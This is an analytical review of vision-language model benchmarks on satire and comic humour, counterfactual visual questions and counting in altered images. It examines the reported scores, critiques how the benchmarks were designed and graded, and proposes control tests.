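Each image in *YesBut* has two halves that conflict. For example, one half shows someone sending a heartfelt "wish you were here" message, and the other shows the sender sitting on a toilet. Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) started with 283 such drawings from an account on X, then used an image generator to redraw one or both halves as stick figures. A student judged whether each new combination was still satirical. The dataset has 2,547 images, of which 1,084 are satirical and 1,463 are not.

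In the detection task, a model classifies an image as satirical or not. The highest accuracy was 57.0%, from Kosmos-2 (2023) with step-by-step prompting, and GPT-4 (2023) reached 55.4%. Always answering no would score 57.4%. Kosmos-2 without step-by-step prompting had the best F1 score, a measure that combines the share of satirical images a model finds with the share of its satirical labels that are correct. Its accuracy of 42.56% and F1 of 59.71% are exactly what a program would get by labelling every image satirical, though Nandy and colleagues attribute its F1 score to its ability to link words to parts of an image.

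For the completion task, a model sees one half of an image and chooses the other half from two options. Gemini (2023) scored highest, at 61.8%, and GPT-4 scored 58.7%. There were only 150 questions, so random guessing would often score anywhere between 42% and 58%. The two options are also drawn in different styles, one with flat stick figures and the other with three-dimensional ones, which could mislead a model that understands the joke.

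The contrast between detection and explanation is most striking in a separate set of 119 real photographs, all of them satirical. GPT-4 recognised 93% as satirical but explained only 46% correctly, according to human judges. Gemini recognised 81% and explained 19%. Because the set contains no ordinary photographs, a bias towards answering yes could account for much of the success at detection. The explanations are better evidence of understanding, and GPT-4 missed the point of more than half of the photographs even when told that there was a joke to find.

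### Good explanations with wrong labels

Comics with several panels can test more of the steps in understanding a joke. *Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,800 of them and had models identify the most important panel, classify the style of humour, put the panels in order and explain the joke. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) had an F1 of only 0.50 on style, yet human raters gave its explanations an average of 5.8 out of 7.

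One comic illustrates the mismatch. One character talks about locks and Houdini while another struggles with a script that misreads spaces. The script is in Bash, a language for controlling computers. When the first character wonders how Houdini always escaped handcuffs, the other replies, "Backslashes?" GPT-4o labelled this a pun, but the official label was "comparison". Its explanation mentioned the wordplay on backslashes and escaping, and both raters gave the explanation 6. LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) chose the official label, but in its explanation the character discovers that a lock is fake, and both raters gave that explanation 1.

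Ryan and colleagues take this as a sign that accurate classification doesn't guarantee a meaningful interpretation. That is true of LLaVA's answer, but a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's is that its label was right. In Bash, putting a backslash before a space is called "escaping" it, so the comic does rely on a pun. GPT-4o also lost points across the dataset by listing too many styles. Annotators settled on a single style for 2,052 comics, while GPT-4o named three or more for 1,601.

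A second comic has the reverse pattern. Someone in a kayak invites a friend to explore the future, and the friend asks whether the kayak travels through time. It does, "just like everything else". GPT-4o put the panels in the right order and read the words correctly, so it had the information it needed, but it explained the joke as the absurdity of using a kayak as a time machine. It missed that everything travels into the future simply by existing, and the raters gave it 3 and 1.

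In a third comic, GPT-4o got the order wrong but still gave an explanation that raters found reasonable. The comics kept their normal layout, and only the numbers printed on the panels were shuffled. A model can therefore read the comic correctly from left to right and still fail the ordering task by answering "1, 2, 3, 4" without checking the numbers.

### Working out what a speaker wants

People also use sarcasm and hints to make requests, and the same words can mean different things in different places. *VAGUE*, by Nam, Ahn and colleagues (2025), pairs 1,677 scenes from films and first-person videos with an ambiguous remark to someone in the picture. In one, a speaker asks whether somebody forgot to pay the electricity bill. The picture shows people at a dimly lit dining table, and the speaker wants the lamp adjusted. Each of the three distractors corresponds to a different mistake:

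- Check for billing errors, which takes the remark literally.
- Open the curtains, which would make sense if there were any.
- Check the candle, which belongs to an imaginary scene.

Nam and colleagues gave models the remark alone, the remark with a short caption that the same model had written for the picture, or the remark with the picture itself. Chance is 25%, and these are the scores on the film scenes:

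| Model | Remark alone | With its own caption | With the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.4% | 69.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 43.2% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 29.6% | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 11.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% |

The picture matters a great deal, but it isn't always necessary. GPT-4o answered almost half of the questions correctly from the remark alone, perhaps because it could rule out the literal option and guess what people usually want. GPT-4o also had the advantage of having written the remarks and options, which people then filtered, but Gemini did nearly as well without that advantage. The smallest model in the table scored far below chance without the picture, probably because it tended to choose the literal option.

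GPT-4o also did better with its own caption than with the picture. It could evidently extract much of the information it needed, but it used that information less reliably when it had to extract and interpret it at once. This comparison tests how a model uses what it sees more directly than the New Yorker results do, because those compare a model's vision with a person's, while here the same model's vision supplies the information in both conditions.

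On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 94%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 72.3% and GPT-4o 62.3%. The most common error was choosing the literal distractor, so Nam and colleagues conclude that models perceive the pictures but fail to reason with them. That conclusion fits Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which chose the literal distractor in 60 of its 111 errors. It fits GPT-4o less well, because in 88 of its 151 errors GPT-4o chose an imaginary scene or an absent object, which the designers intended as signs of misreading the picture.

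Telling the models to reason step by step about the picture raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set by 1.8 points and Gemini's by 3.8. The literal errors fell for GPT-4o but rose slightly for Gemini, so the prompt doesn't reliably reduce them.

### Does success in one format predict success in another?

Across models of very different strength, those that do well on one humour task tend to do well on others. Among the nine models that Vural and colleagues tested without special training, matching and ranking scores have a correlation of about 0.9. In *Humor in Pixels*, the models that classified humour best also tended to explain it best. Larger and newer models are usually better at everything, so we would expect this pattern even if the tasks required quite different skills.

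Among strong models, a score on one humour task is a worse predictor of the score on another. After Vural and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on New Yorker material, it beat o3 by 13 points at ranking but was 14 points behind at matching. Liang and colleagues ran the same models on seven humour benchmarks, and the best model varied by task. GPT-4o was far ahead on New Yorker matching, but Qwen3.5-27B beat it at choosing the moral of a two-panel comic (84.7% against 80.4%). Some of the differences may be technical. Gemma-4-31B counted the characters in manga panels correctly only 13% of the time, while a model a quarter of its size was correct 94% of the time, which looks more like a fault in the test than a lack of ability.

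Extra reasoning also helps in some formats and hurts in others. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) was 17 points better than the ordinary version at detecting dark humour, but 4 points worse at matching New Yorker captions and 12 points worse at filling in blanks about memes.

Even a strong correlation between models is weak evidence about a particular joke. GPT-4o classified the Houdini comic "wrongly" but explained it well, and classified the kayak comic correctly but explained it badly. To find out whether a model understands the jokes it gets right, researchers need to collect a choice and an explanation for each item and count how often both are correct.

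### How a fluent but wrong explanation gets a good grade

Explanations are the most revealing format, but only if someone can grade them. The easiest method is to compare a model's text with a human reference. BLEU and ROUGE-L count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. None of them measures whether the explanation is true. GPT-4's mistake about the cavepeople would lower its scores very little, because swapping "cave" for "hole" leaves almost every other word in place.

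These automatic measures have ranked models in the wrong order. Hessel and colleagues' judges preferred GPT-4's explanations to GPT-3's in 93% of cases, yet GPT-3 had a slightly higher BLEU score. *SatireDecoder* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse discrepancy on *YesBut*. People judged 58% of GPT-4's explanations correct and 15% of Kosmos-2's, but Kosmos-2 had the higher automatic average (0.319 against 0.306).

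The human judgements make the results for *SatireDecoder* easier to trust. This prompting method uses separate models to list the objects in each half of the image, describe the scenes and point out how they differ. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of correct explanations rose from 61% to 71%. The list of differences already contains part of the inference, like the note about the vendor on the pyramid, so the gain comes from the whole system and not just from Qwen.

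*CARGO-T* (Nandy, Seetharaman and colleagues, August 2026) tests a different prompt. The model first writes computer code for a graph of causes and effects, such as high heels leading to discomfort, and then uses the graph to explain the joke. The paper reports gains over other prompting methods of roughly 1–20% in explanation and 1–3% in detection, but the explanations were graded only automatically. On *YesBut*, the method raised GPT-4o-mini's BERTScore from 0.853 to 0.869. In Jiang and colleagues' results, Kosmos-2 beat GPT-4 on BERTScore by almost the same margin, although it was correct only about a quarter as often. The higher score for *CARGO-T* may therefore reflect better explanations or just wording closer to the reference explanations.

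Human ratings are better but can still be generous. In *Humor in Pixels*, GPT-4o's explanations averaged 5.8 out of 7, but when judges chose the best of seven explanations for each of 70 comics, they picked the human one 48 times and GPT-4o's 14 times. Ryan and colleagues found that models often attributed the humour to absurdity or surprise, which are present in most comics and may not be the point of the joke. Such an explanation contains nothing false, so judges can rate it fairly well on its own and still prefer one that identifies the actual joke.

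Using a model as the judge does not remove the problem. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) compared models' marks for image captions with human ratings and concluded that such judges can rank but cannot score. Vural and colleagues used a language model to mark reasoning about New Yorker cartoons for its style and its attention to visual details, without telling it the right answer. When either mark was above 80% of the maximum, the chosen caption was correct in just over 70% of cases, so more than a quarter of this reasoning may have led to the wrong caption. In one example, a model trained partly on such marks tried to explain a joke that depends on a Superman catchphrase. It cited a flying pose that wasn't in the cartoon, and never mentioned the catchphrase.

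## Can models reason about a change that a question asks them to imagine?

Grading the explanation of a joke takes a careful judge. A question with a counterfactual premise, such as how many cats there would be if the TV was off, usually has one right answer, so grading is easy. But a wrong answer doesn't reveal which step failed. With the cats, there are several possibilities:

- **Seeing:** the model miscounts the cats, or doesn't notice that some are only on the screen.
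- **Applying the change:** it ignores the premise, or doesn't work out that the cats on the screen would disappear.
- **Calculating:** it knows which cats would disappear but gets the subtraction wrong.

Researchers make similar distinctions for text-only models. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates working out what causes what from reasoning about the change. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses open-ended questions, and a good answer must stay faithful to the premise and trace its consequences.

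Most models tested in 2023 and 2024 did much worse on questions about pictures when the questions asked them to imagine a change. In a 2026 test about moving objects around a room, the best models got about 40% right, while people got more than 80%. Only some of these tests show which step failed.

### How C-VQA adds premises to ordinary questions

The benchmark from *What If the TV Was Off?* is called *C-VQA*. Zhang and colleagues took 3,144 photographs with questions from VQAv2, an older visual benchmark, and added a premise to each question. The questions fall into three groups:

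- **Direct counting** (1,150 questions, "numerical direct" in the paper). The premise states a change in number, as in "How many birds would there be if 2 birds flew away?"
- **Indirect counting** (864 questions, "numerical indirect"). The model has to work out how the premise affects the number, as with the cats.
- **Yes/no** (1,130 questions, "boolean"). The premise is meant to reverse the answer, as in "Would the cat be asleep if it was woken up?"

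For direct counting, a model only has to count the objects, such as birds, and then do a sum, which doesn't require the picture. Indirect counting usually requires more visual information, such as which cats are on the screen.

The team wrote 200 questions for each group by hand and gave them to ChatGPT as examples for generating the rest. ChatGPT had no access to the pictures or to the objects' positions and colours, and it tended to write premises that removed every object, so people wrote all the indirect counting questions. For the yes/no questions, ChatGPT's premises often left the answer unchanged or impossible to determine, so the team prompted it to reverse the answer first and then write a premise that would make the new answer true.

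At least two people checked each image, corrected wrong answers and removed ambiguous questions. The checks were needed because even the instructions to ChatGPT contain a mistake. In one worked example, one of two zebras leaves and two more arrive. The calculation correctly gives three, but the answer is given as one.

*C-VQA* also has 3,000 synthetic puzzles with four answer options each. A program drew flowers inside and outside coloured polygons, or dots in six circles, and filled in question templates. In one template, the question is how many dots would remain if a given number were removed. Because the program generated the images, it can calculate the answers without human annotators.

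The puzzles revealed little about counterfactual reasoning because the models couldn't solve them even without a premise, so adding one could hardly lower their scores. One version of InstructBLIP (2023) scored 26.9% on the original puzzles and 25.7% on the changed ones, where chance is 25%. It also gave random answers when asked only to count the flowers. BLIP-2 (2023) chose option D for most puzzles.

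### Large drops, and a drop of zero

On the photographs, the original questions give a more useful baseline. Each cell below gives accuracy without the premise, then with it:

| Model, tested in 2023 | Direct counting | Indirect counting | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1% → 30.7% | 69.2% → 29.4% | 88.1% → 49.3% |
| BLIP-2 | 43.4% → 32.3% | 49.1% → 37.5% | 77.8% → 75.1% |
| LLaVA-7B | 38.8% → 38.8% | 42.0% → 37.5% | 60.7% → 55.9% |
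| VisProg | 40.3% → 39.9% | 38.4% → 16.8% | 75.4% → 29.5% |
| ViperGPT | 83.8% → 71.4% | 78.6% → 30.2% | 95.0% → 28.2% |
| GPT-4V, 10% sample | 50.4% → 14.6% | 56.8% → 40.7% | 65.9% → 48.0% |

LLaVA-7B's direct counting score didn't fall at all, but this doesn't show robust reasoning, because the model answered fewer than four in ten of the original questions correctly and its score had little room to fall. A large drop can also overstate how much worse one model is than another. Qwen-VL-Chat lost 34 points but ended up only 8 points below LLaVA-7B.

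The larger LLaVA-13B also scored the same on the original and changed questions in direct counting, at 31.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that it often got the changed question right and the original wrong. The two averages can therefore be equal even when the model gets only one question right in many pairs, which pair accuracy would reveal.

Errors are easier to locate in ViperGPT and VisProg because a language model writes a short program, which calls image-recognition tools and returns the answer. Zhang and colleagues read some of ViperGPT's programs and found that many of those for photographs misrepresented the imagined change or left it out. On the synthetic puzzles, the programs were often correct, but ViperGPT failed because it had no tool for checking whether a flower was inside a polygon.

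A second experiment supports this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues kept ViperGPT's tools but replaced ChatGPT, which had written the programs, with each of six other models. The seven versions scored between 72.8% and 83.8% on the original direct counting questions, and between 50.8% and 72.4% with the premise added. The tools were the same throughout, so much of the loss must come from how the program handled the premise. On indirect counting, no version scored above 30.2% with the premise, though some errors may come from the additional things the program had to find in the picture.

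GPT-4V's results are harder to explain. It did far worse on direct counting than on indirect counting, although direct counting needs less reasoning. Its sample had only about 115 direct questions, but that is enough to rule out chance as the main cause. GPT-4V also trailed Qwen-VL-Chat on the original questions, so part of the problem may be how it worded its answers or how the researchers scored them, and the 14.6% is weak evidence that it couldn't add.

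Telling models to think step by step didn't help either. On the changed direct questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 went from 41.0% to 41.7%, and InstructBLIP at the same size fell from 41.7% to 34.2%.

### What can the yes/no questions detect?

The premises reverse the correct answers to the yes/no questions, so a model that ignores the premises and repeats its original answers scores 100% minus its original accuracy. For example, a model that answered 90% of the original questions correctly would score 10%.

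Now suppose the model has learned to reverse its answer whenever it sees "if". It scores 90%, the same as on the original questions, without using the meaning of any premise. The yes/no questions can therefore detect a model that ignores premises, but they can't distinguish one that reasons from one that reverses its answers automatically.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often each model reversed its answer. Let *a* be its original accuracy and *p* the share of answers it reverses. If every premise reverses the right answer, and the model is equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, its score with the premises is:

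*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

Solving for *p* gives about 10% for VisProg, 26% for ViperGPT, 49% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 95% for BLIP-2. VisProg scored 29.5%, close to the 24.6% that a model ignoring the premises would have scored. ViperGPT's 28.2% is also well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it mostly kept answering the original question.

Qwen-VL-Chat may have scored 49.3% by guessing, or by handling half of the premises properly and ignoring the rest. Always answering "no" would have scored 55.1%, the share of questions for which "no" is the right answer.

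BLIP-2's small drop is the hardest result to interpret, although it looks like the best. The model could have reasoned, reversed its answers automatically, or relied on the wording of the questions. The examples for ChatGPT include questions that anyone can answer without a picture, such as "Would these vegetables be cooked if they were raw?" and "Would the sky be clear if it was cloudy?"

To catch automatic reversal, a benchmark needs premises that leave the answer unchanged. For the vegetables, one could add a question about whether they would be cooked if the plate was blue. These controls are invariance tests of the kind that Ribeiro and colleagues used on text. If each picture has one premise that reverses the answer and one that is irrelevant, a model with 90% original accuracy would get these scores:

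| What the model does | Premise reverses answer | Irrelevant premise | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every premise | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Reverses its answer at every "if" | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Applies each premise correctly | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both shortcuts would average 50% across the two columns, so the pair accuracy in the last column separates them from reasoning most clearly. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) uses a similar scoring rule in *WhatIfVis*, a test with altered images. The controls would not solve the problem with the raw vegetables, since a model could still use the wording to identify which premises matter. Solving it requires either different questions or a test without the pictures.

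### Believing the picture, or not seeing it

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tried to fix some of these problems in *Eyes Can Deceive*. Their benchmark, *CFMM*, has 1,200 photographs, each with an ordinary question and a counterfactual one that share the same two answer options. People wrote the questions, which cover number, colour, size, shape, direction and common sense.

At least one author checked every question for a premise that contained the answer, as in asking what colour a bus would be if someone painted it blue. Some questions can still be answered without the picture. One asks which country the scene might show if the people were Chinese, with Japan and China as the options. Another asks what shape a pie would be if someone folded it in half.

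In some *CFMM* questions, the imagined change doesn't affect the answer. One photograph shows a man riding an escalator with a suitcase, and the question is whether he would be going up or down if the suitcase were red. But the published scores don't separate these questions from the others, so the questions can't serve as controls.

Li and colleagues tested seven open models. InfMLLM did best on the ordinary questions, averaging 78.8% across the six subjects, but it averaged only 50.4% on the counterfactual ones, about the same as guessing. It got both questions right in 32.1% of pairs, compared with 25% by chance. Neither *CFMM* nor *C-VQA* has a human baseline, so we don't know how many of the errors come from unclear questions.

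Models that got the ordinary question right were slightly more likely to get the counterfactual one wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that models answer from what the picture shows and ignore the premise. A model that gets the counterfactual question right may have misread the picture and then ignored the premise, so that the two mistakes cancel out.

Whether this explanation fits depends on the subject. The published accuracies for Qwen-VL (2023) are enough to work out how its answers were distributed:

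| Which answers were right | Number questions | Size questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 31.0% | 17.4% |
| Only the ordinary one | 53.7% | 37.9% |
| Only the counterfactual one | 12.1% | 36.9% |
| Neither | 3.2% | 7.7% |

When the two right answers differ, getting exactly one right means choosing the same option both times. Qwen-VL did this in about two-thirds of the question pairs about number, and in most of those it chose the number shown in the picture. We would expect this from a model that can count but ignores the premise.

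The model also gave the same answer to both questions in about three-quarters of the size pairs, but that answer matched the visible scene only about half of the time. It scored 55.4% on the ordinary size questions, such as whether an elephant or a tyre is larger, so it can hardly have been relying on the image. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it takes whichever option the model assigns a higher probability, and a general preference for one word over another could decide the answer.

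Adding one worked example to the prompt raised Qwen-VL's accuracy on the counterfactual number questions from 43.1% to 59.5%. The example gave no information about the new picture, so some of the model's earlier errors must have come from failing to use the premise correctly. But InfMLLM's accuracy dropped from 54.6% to 50.6%, so the improvement wasn't general.

Two answers that Qwen-VL wrote out in full show different failures. In the first, the premise was that a table on the left and a sofa on the right had swapped places. Qwen-VL described their original positions but failed to apply the change, concluding that the table would still be on the left. In the second, the premise was that one person left a restaurant and another couple arrived. Qwen-VL had described two couples in the restaurant, so the answer should have been five people. It took the premise into account but confused couples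 with people, added two and one, and answered three.

### Questions selected because models failed them

A counterfactual test also appears in *MMDT*, a large set of safety and reliability tests by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They started with 2,000 questions about photographs for each type of task, used a language model to add premises, and kept 125 questions each on objects, numbers, attributes and positions. They chose the questions on which other models did well without the premise but failed once it was added. These are some of the results:

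| Model | Objects | Numbers | Attributes | Positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | 26.4% | 26.7% | 6.4% | 20.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 21.6% | 49.9% | 23.2% | 17.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4V (2023) | 66.4% | 58.9% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 64.8% | 78.7% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 50.7% |

LLaVA's 19.9% comes from questions at the hard end of a much larger set, so it does not mean that the model fails four out of five counterfactual questions in general. A random sample would almost certainly have given a higher score. Models that resemble those used to select the questions are also at a disadvantage, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. This selection method also tends to keep questions with wrong official answers unless people catch them, because they look like questions that every model fails.

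The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same task. GPT-4o did much better than LLaVA on objects and numbers, but the object questions can be easy to answer from the text. In one, a surfboard is leaning on a wheelbarrow, and the model has to say what the surfboard would be leaning on if a garden bench replaced the wheelbarrow. The model can answer correctly by copying "garden bench" from the question. The number scores also give partial credit, since a question can cover three kinds of object and the score is the share that the model counted correctly.

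Questions about attributes and positions require a second piece of visual information. A model has to look at the sinks to say what a television would be made of if it swapped materials with them. It also has to locate a cup to say where a spoon would be relative to a bowl that had swapped places with the cup. No model scored above 32% on either task. For positions, where there are four possible answers, this is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The low scores could come from failing to find the second object or from failing to carry out the swap, and the results don't show which.

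The video successor, *VMDT* (2025), makes it harder to copy the answer from the premise. An object question can contain several replacements at once, with toasters for machines, scarves for cloths, robots for people and helmets for wheels. The right answer is always among them, but the model has to recognise the original object to know which replacement to choose. For counting, by contrast, a model only has to add or subtract the number stated in the premise.

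### Moving objects in photographs of real rooms

In *MindEdit-Bench*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask about changes that are harder to express as arithmetic. They photographed 120 indoor scenes that were not in any public dataset, taking three smartphone pictures for each set of questions. Software estimated depth in each picture, combined the three into a three-dimensional map, and calculated what would happen if an object moved. Annotators checked all 1,172 candidate questions, correcting 245 answers and rejecting 169 questions, which left 1,003.

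Only two of the six tasks, with 346 questions between them, involve moving an object. The other four cover the scene as it is, the movement of the camera, or the view from another position. In the spatial editing task, a question might describe moving a nightstand 3.5 metres towards the camera, and the model has to give the nightstand's new direction and distance from the sofa. In visibility editing, the model has to choose the move that would make an object appear in another photograph or disappear from it.

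The main test told models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Yu and colleagues also ran four of the 15 models with an instruction to reason step by step:

| Who answers | Spatial editing | Visibility editing | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.7% | about 10% | – |
| Average of 15 models | 20.1% | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 28.4% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
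| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 15.3% | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 27.7% | 40.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 36.9% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, step by step | 36.7% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| People, majority of three | 80.8% | 87.0% | 87.9% |

GPT-5.4's score on visibility editing more than doubled when it could reason, so its original score reflects the instructions more than its ability. The step-by-step runs still had a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which may have restricted models that normally reason at length. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score barely changed, and no configuration came near the human scores. Those human scores are majority votes, which usually beat a single person, so the gap between the models and a typical person is probably a little smaller than the table shows.

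The low scores on the editing tasks don't prove that imagining the change is the main difficulty. On average, the models did just as badly at identifying how the camera had moved between two photographs (20.0%), which requires no counterfactual premise. Yu and colleagues advise against ranking the tasks by difficulty because they have different numbers of options and different filters. Still, a model that can't work out the layout of a room has little chance of predicting what moving the nightstand would do.

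In the spatial editing task, models chose the right option only 7.4% of the time when the object ended up directly in front of or behind the reference object from the camera's viewpoint, compared with 18.0% when it ended up directly to the left or right. Models were similarly weak on depth in the camera task, where only the camera moves, so the problem seems to be mainly one of perception. When models got the direction wrong, they chose a neighbouring direction more often than random guessing would, and the opposite direction less often, which suggests they had a rough idea of where things were.

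Models also did better on spatial editing questions when the object moved in a straight line (21.8% correct) than when it rotated around another object (13.5%). Both kinds of question have the same format, so the difference probably reflects how hard the change is to apply. However, rotation also requires the model to locate the object at the centre, which could add perception errors.

In visibility editing, several weaker models mostly avoided choosing a move. The Qwen3-VL-8B version of SenseNova-SI-1.1 answered "none of the above" 95.1% of the time, although this was correct for only 14.2% of the questions. Its accuracy was 12.4%, slightly above random guessing and slightly below the 14.2% it would have scored by always choosing that option. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "none of the above" 14.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as that option was correct.

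A follow-up could separate the steps by giving the same model three tasks for each question. The model would first describe where the nightstand and sofa are now, which tests seeing. It would then answer the original question from the photographs, and finally from a written list of the objects' true positions. If the list brought GPT-5.4 or Gemini close to the human score, the main problem would be seeing. If it didn't, the models would be failing to apply the change or to calculate its result, and a further test that gave them the nightstand's new position could show which.

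## When a picture is altered, do models report what it shows or what they expect?

To work out where a nightstand would be after a move, a model has to perceive the room, apply the change and calculate the result. A counterfactual image already shows the change, so the model only has to report it. If a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, it may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or it may have relied on its prior that dogs have four legs.

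When asked to count things in altered pictures, models from 2025 usually gave the answer that would have been right for an ordinary picture. Expectation explains many of these errors, but not all. When researchers weakened the expectation, models often gave a different wrong answer.

### A fourth stripe and a fifth leg

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, introduced *VLMBias*, a benchmark of small edits to familiar subjects. It covers seven domains:

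- **Animals:** 91 animals with one leg too many, such as three-legged birds and five-legged dogs.
- **Logos:** shoes and cars with an altered emblem, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe.
- **Flags:** national flags with one star or stripe added or removed.
- **Chess pieces:** starting positions in chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) with one piece missing or replaced.
- **Game boards:** boards with one row or column too many or too few.
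- **Optical illusions:** classic illusions, and versions in which the well-known answer is wrong.
- **Patterned grids:** grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

Image generators made and edited the animals and logos, and people rejected any unclear results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the generators, often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. Code produced the images for the other five domains. The benchmark includes each picture in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

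Models are asked two counting questions about each animal ("How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal") and one yes/no question ("Is this an animal with 4 legs?"). The counting questions don't suggest an answer. Some earlier benchmarks put the usual expectation into the question, for example by asking whether a mouse is smaller than a cat when the picture shows the reverse, so a wrong answer might come from the wording rather than from how the model processed the picture.

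The main test covered five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They first correctly answered all 132 questions about unaltered subjects, such as which logo a shoe had and how many stripes were on it. This confirms that the models had learned what the subjects normally look like, but not that they could count, because a model can give the usual number for an ordinary picture without counting.

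On the altered pictures, their average accuracy in counting was 17.05%. In the version that Vo and colleagues published at a conference in 2026, a breakdown of the answers shows how the errors divide:

| Domain | Correct | Expected answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% | 3.7% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 0.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 1.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
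| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 4.3% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% | 34.1% |

Across all seven domains, about 91% of the errors matched the expected answer. The overall average of 17.05% is slightly high because it includes the original versions of the optical illusions, for which the well-known answer is correct. The models got 78.0% of those right but only 23.7% of the altered ones. Without the originals, the overall average would be about 13%.

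The yes/no question had a similar result. The models always recognised the ordinary subjects, but correctly answered "no" for only 25.1% of the altered ones.

The patterned grids are different because the researchers invented them, so no model could have learned the right number for a particular cell. Here, the "expected answer" is the number that would fit the pattern of the neighbouring cells. It accounts for 56% of the errors, so a model can also form an expectation from the rest of the picture. The other 44% are plain miscounts, which suggests these models sometimes struggled to count even a handful of marks.

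### Changing the expectation

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may be answering from expectation, or it may have processed the picture carefully and missed the extra leg. Both produce the same error, so the error can't show which one happened, and neither can the perfect scores on ordinary pictures. A better test changes what the model expects while leaving the relevant part of the picture unchanged.

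Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, with o4-mini losing 6.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.8. The stripes were as visible as before, so the drop is hard to attribute to poor vision. It was small, perhaps because the models had recognised most of the subjects without the names and their accuracy was already low.

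Removing the background had a much larger effect. The team cropped animals to their legs, cut logos out of their surroundings, and redrew flags and boards to look less familiar. Accuracy more than doubled, to 38.1%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Roughly half of that drop went to correct answers and half to other errors, which rose from about 7% to 27% of all answers. We would expect this if the models sometimes miscount even when they don't rely on the prior.

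The background test isn't perfect, because cropping an animal to its legs also makes the legs easier to see. But image size alone made little difference, with accuracy of 15.4% for the smallest versions of the pictures and 18.3% for the largest.

Telling the models to use only what was visible raised accuracy by just 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. A stronger hint had more effect. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini saw two labelled examples, one of them a five-legged animal, and were warned that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the altered animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, although it may sometimes have copied "five" from the example. o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13.0% of its answers, down from 97.3%, but it still counted badly. Only 8.3% of its answers were correct, and nearly four-fifths were neither the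 usual number nor the correct one.

People who looked at the same altered animals for two seconds answered 93.8% of questions correctly, so the extra legs were clear enough to count, although choosing from a list of options is a little easier than producing a number. When participants had only a fifth of a second, they got 50% right and gave the usual number 34% of the time, so people also fall back on expectation when they can't look properly.

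Vo and colleagues also tested whether the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, captures the difference between four-legged and five-legged mammals. A simple classifier trained on the encoder's output told them apart 95.3% of the time. The full model answered "4" for 99.4% of the same pictures and scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing. The encoder's output evidently contained something that distinguished the two groups, but it might not have been the extra leg. The five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, and a classifier could learn to recognise traces of that.

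The way a model counts also matters. Moondream-2B (2025), a very small model that can mark the position of each object, scored 74.4% on the altered animals when the researchers counted its marks. This method requires the model to locate each leg, which gives its prior about the total less influence on the answer. With the same method, however, Moondream scored only 1.8% on the game boards and 0% on the patterned grids.

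### Larger and newer models

A larger language model has more knowledge, which is a disadvantage if it answers from memory. Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) gave the expected answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and was slightly less accurate (13.9% against 16.6%). The two sizes of Pixtral, another open model, also differed in how often they gave the expected answer, but the larger one was slightly more accurate.

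Reasoning helped in some domains. The three reasoning models in the main test scored 27–44% on chess pieces, while the other two scored about 9%. On animals, none of the three reached 1%. o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions, perhaps because a question about a dog's legs looked too easy to need any. Accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40%, then fell. Vo and colleagues call the decline "overthinking", but the models set the length of their own reasoning, so the longest attempts may have been at the hardest questions.

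Among models released later in 2025, Grok-4 scored 17.7% and GPT-5 scored 30.7%. Most of GPT-5's improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%. It got only 4.8% of the altered animals right. These results don't cover the leading closed models of 2026, but *Seeing or Knowing?* tested two small open models from that year, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, on the *VLMBias* animals, and both scored close to zero. A newer counting benchmark, *CounterCount* (2026), includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

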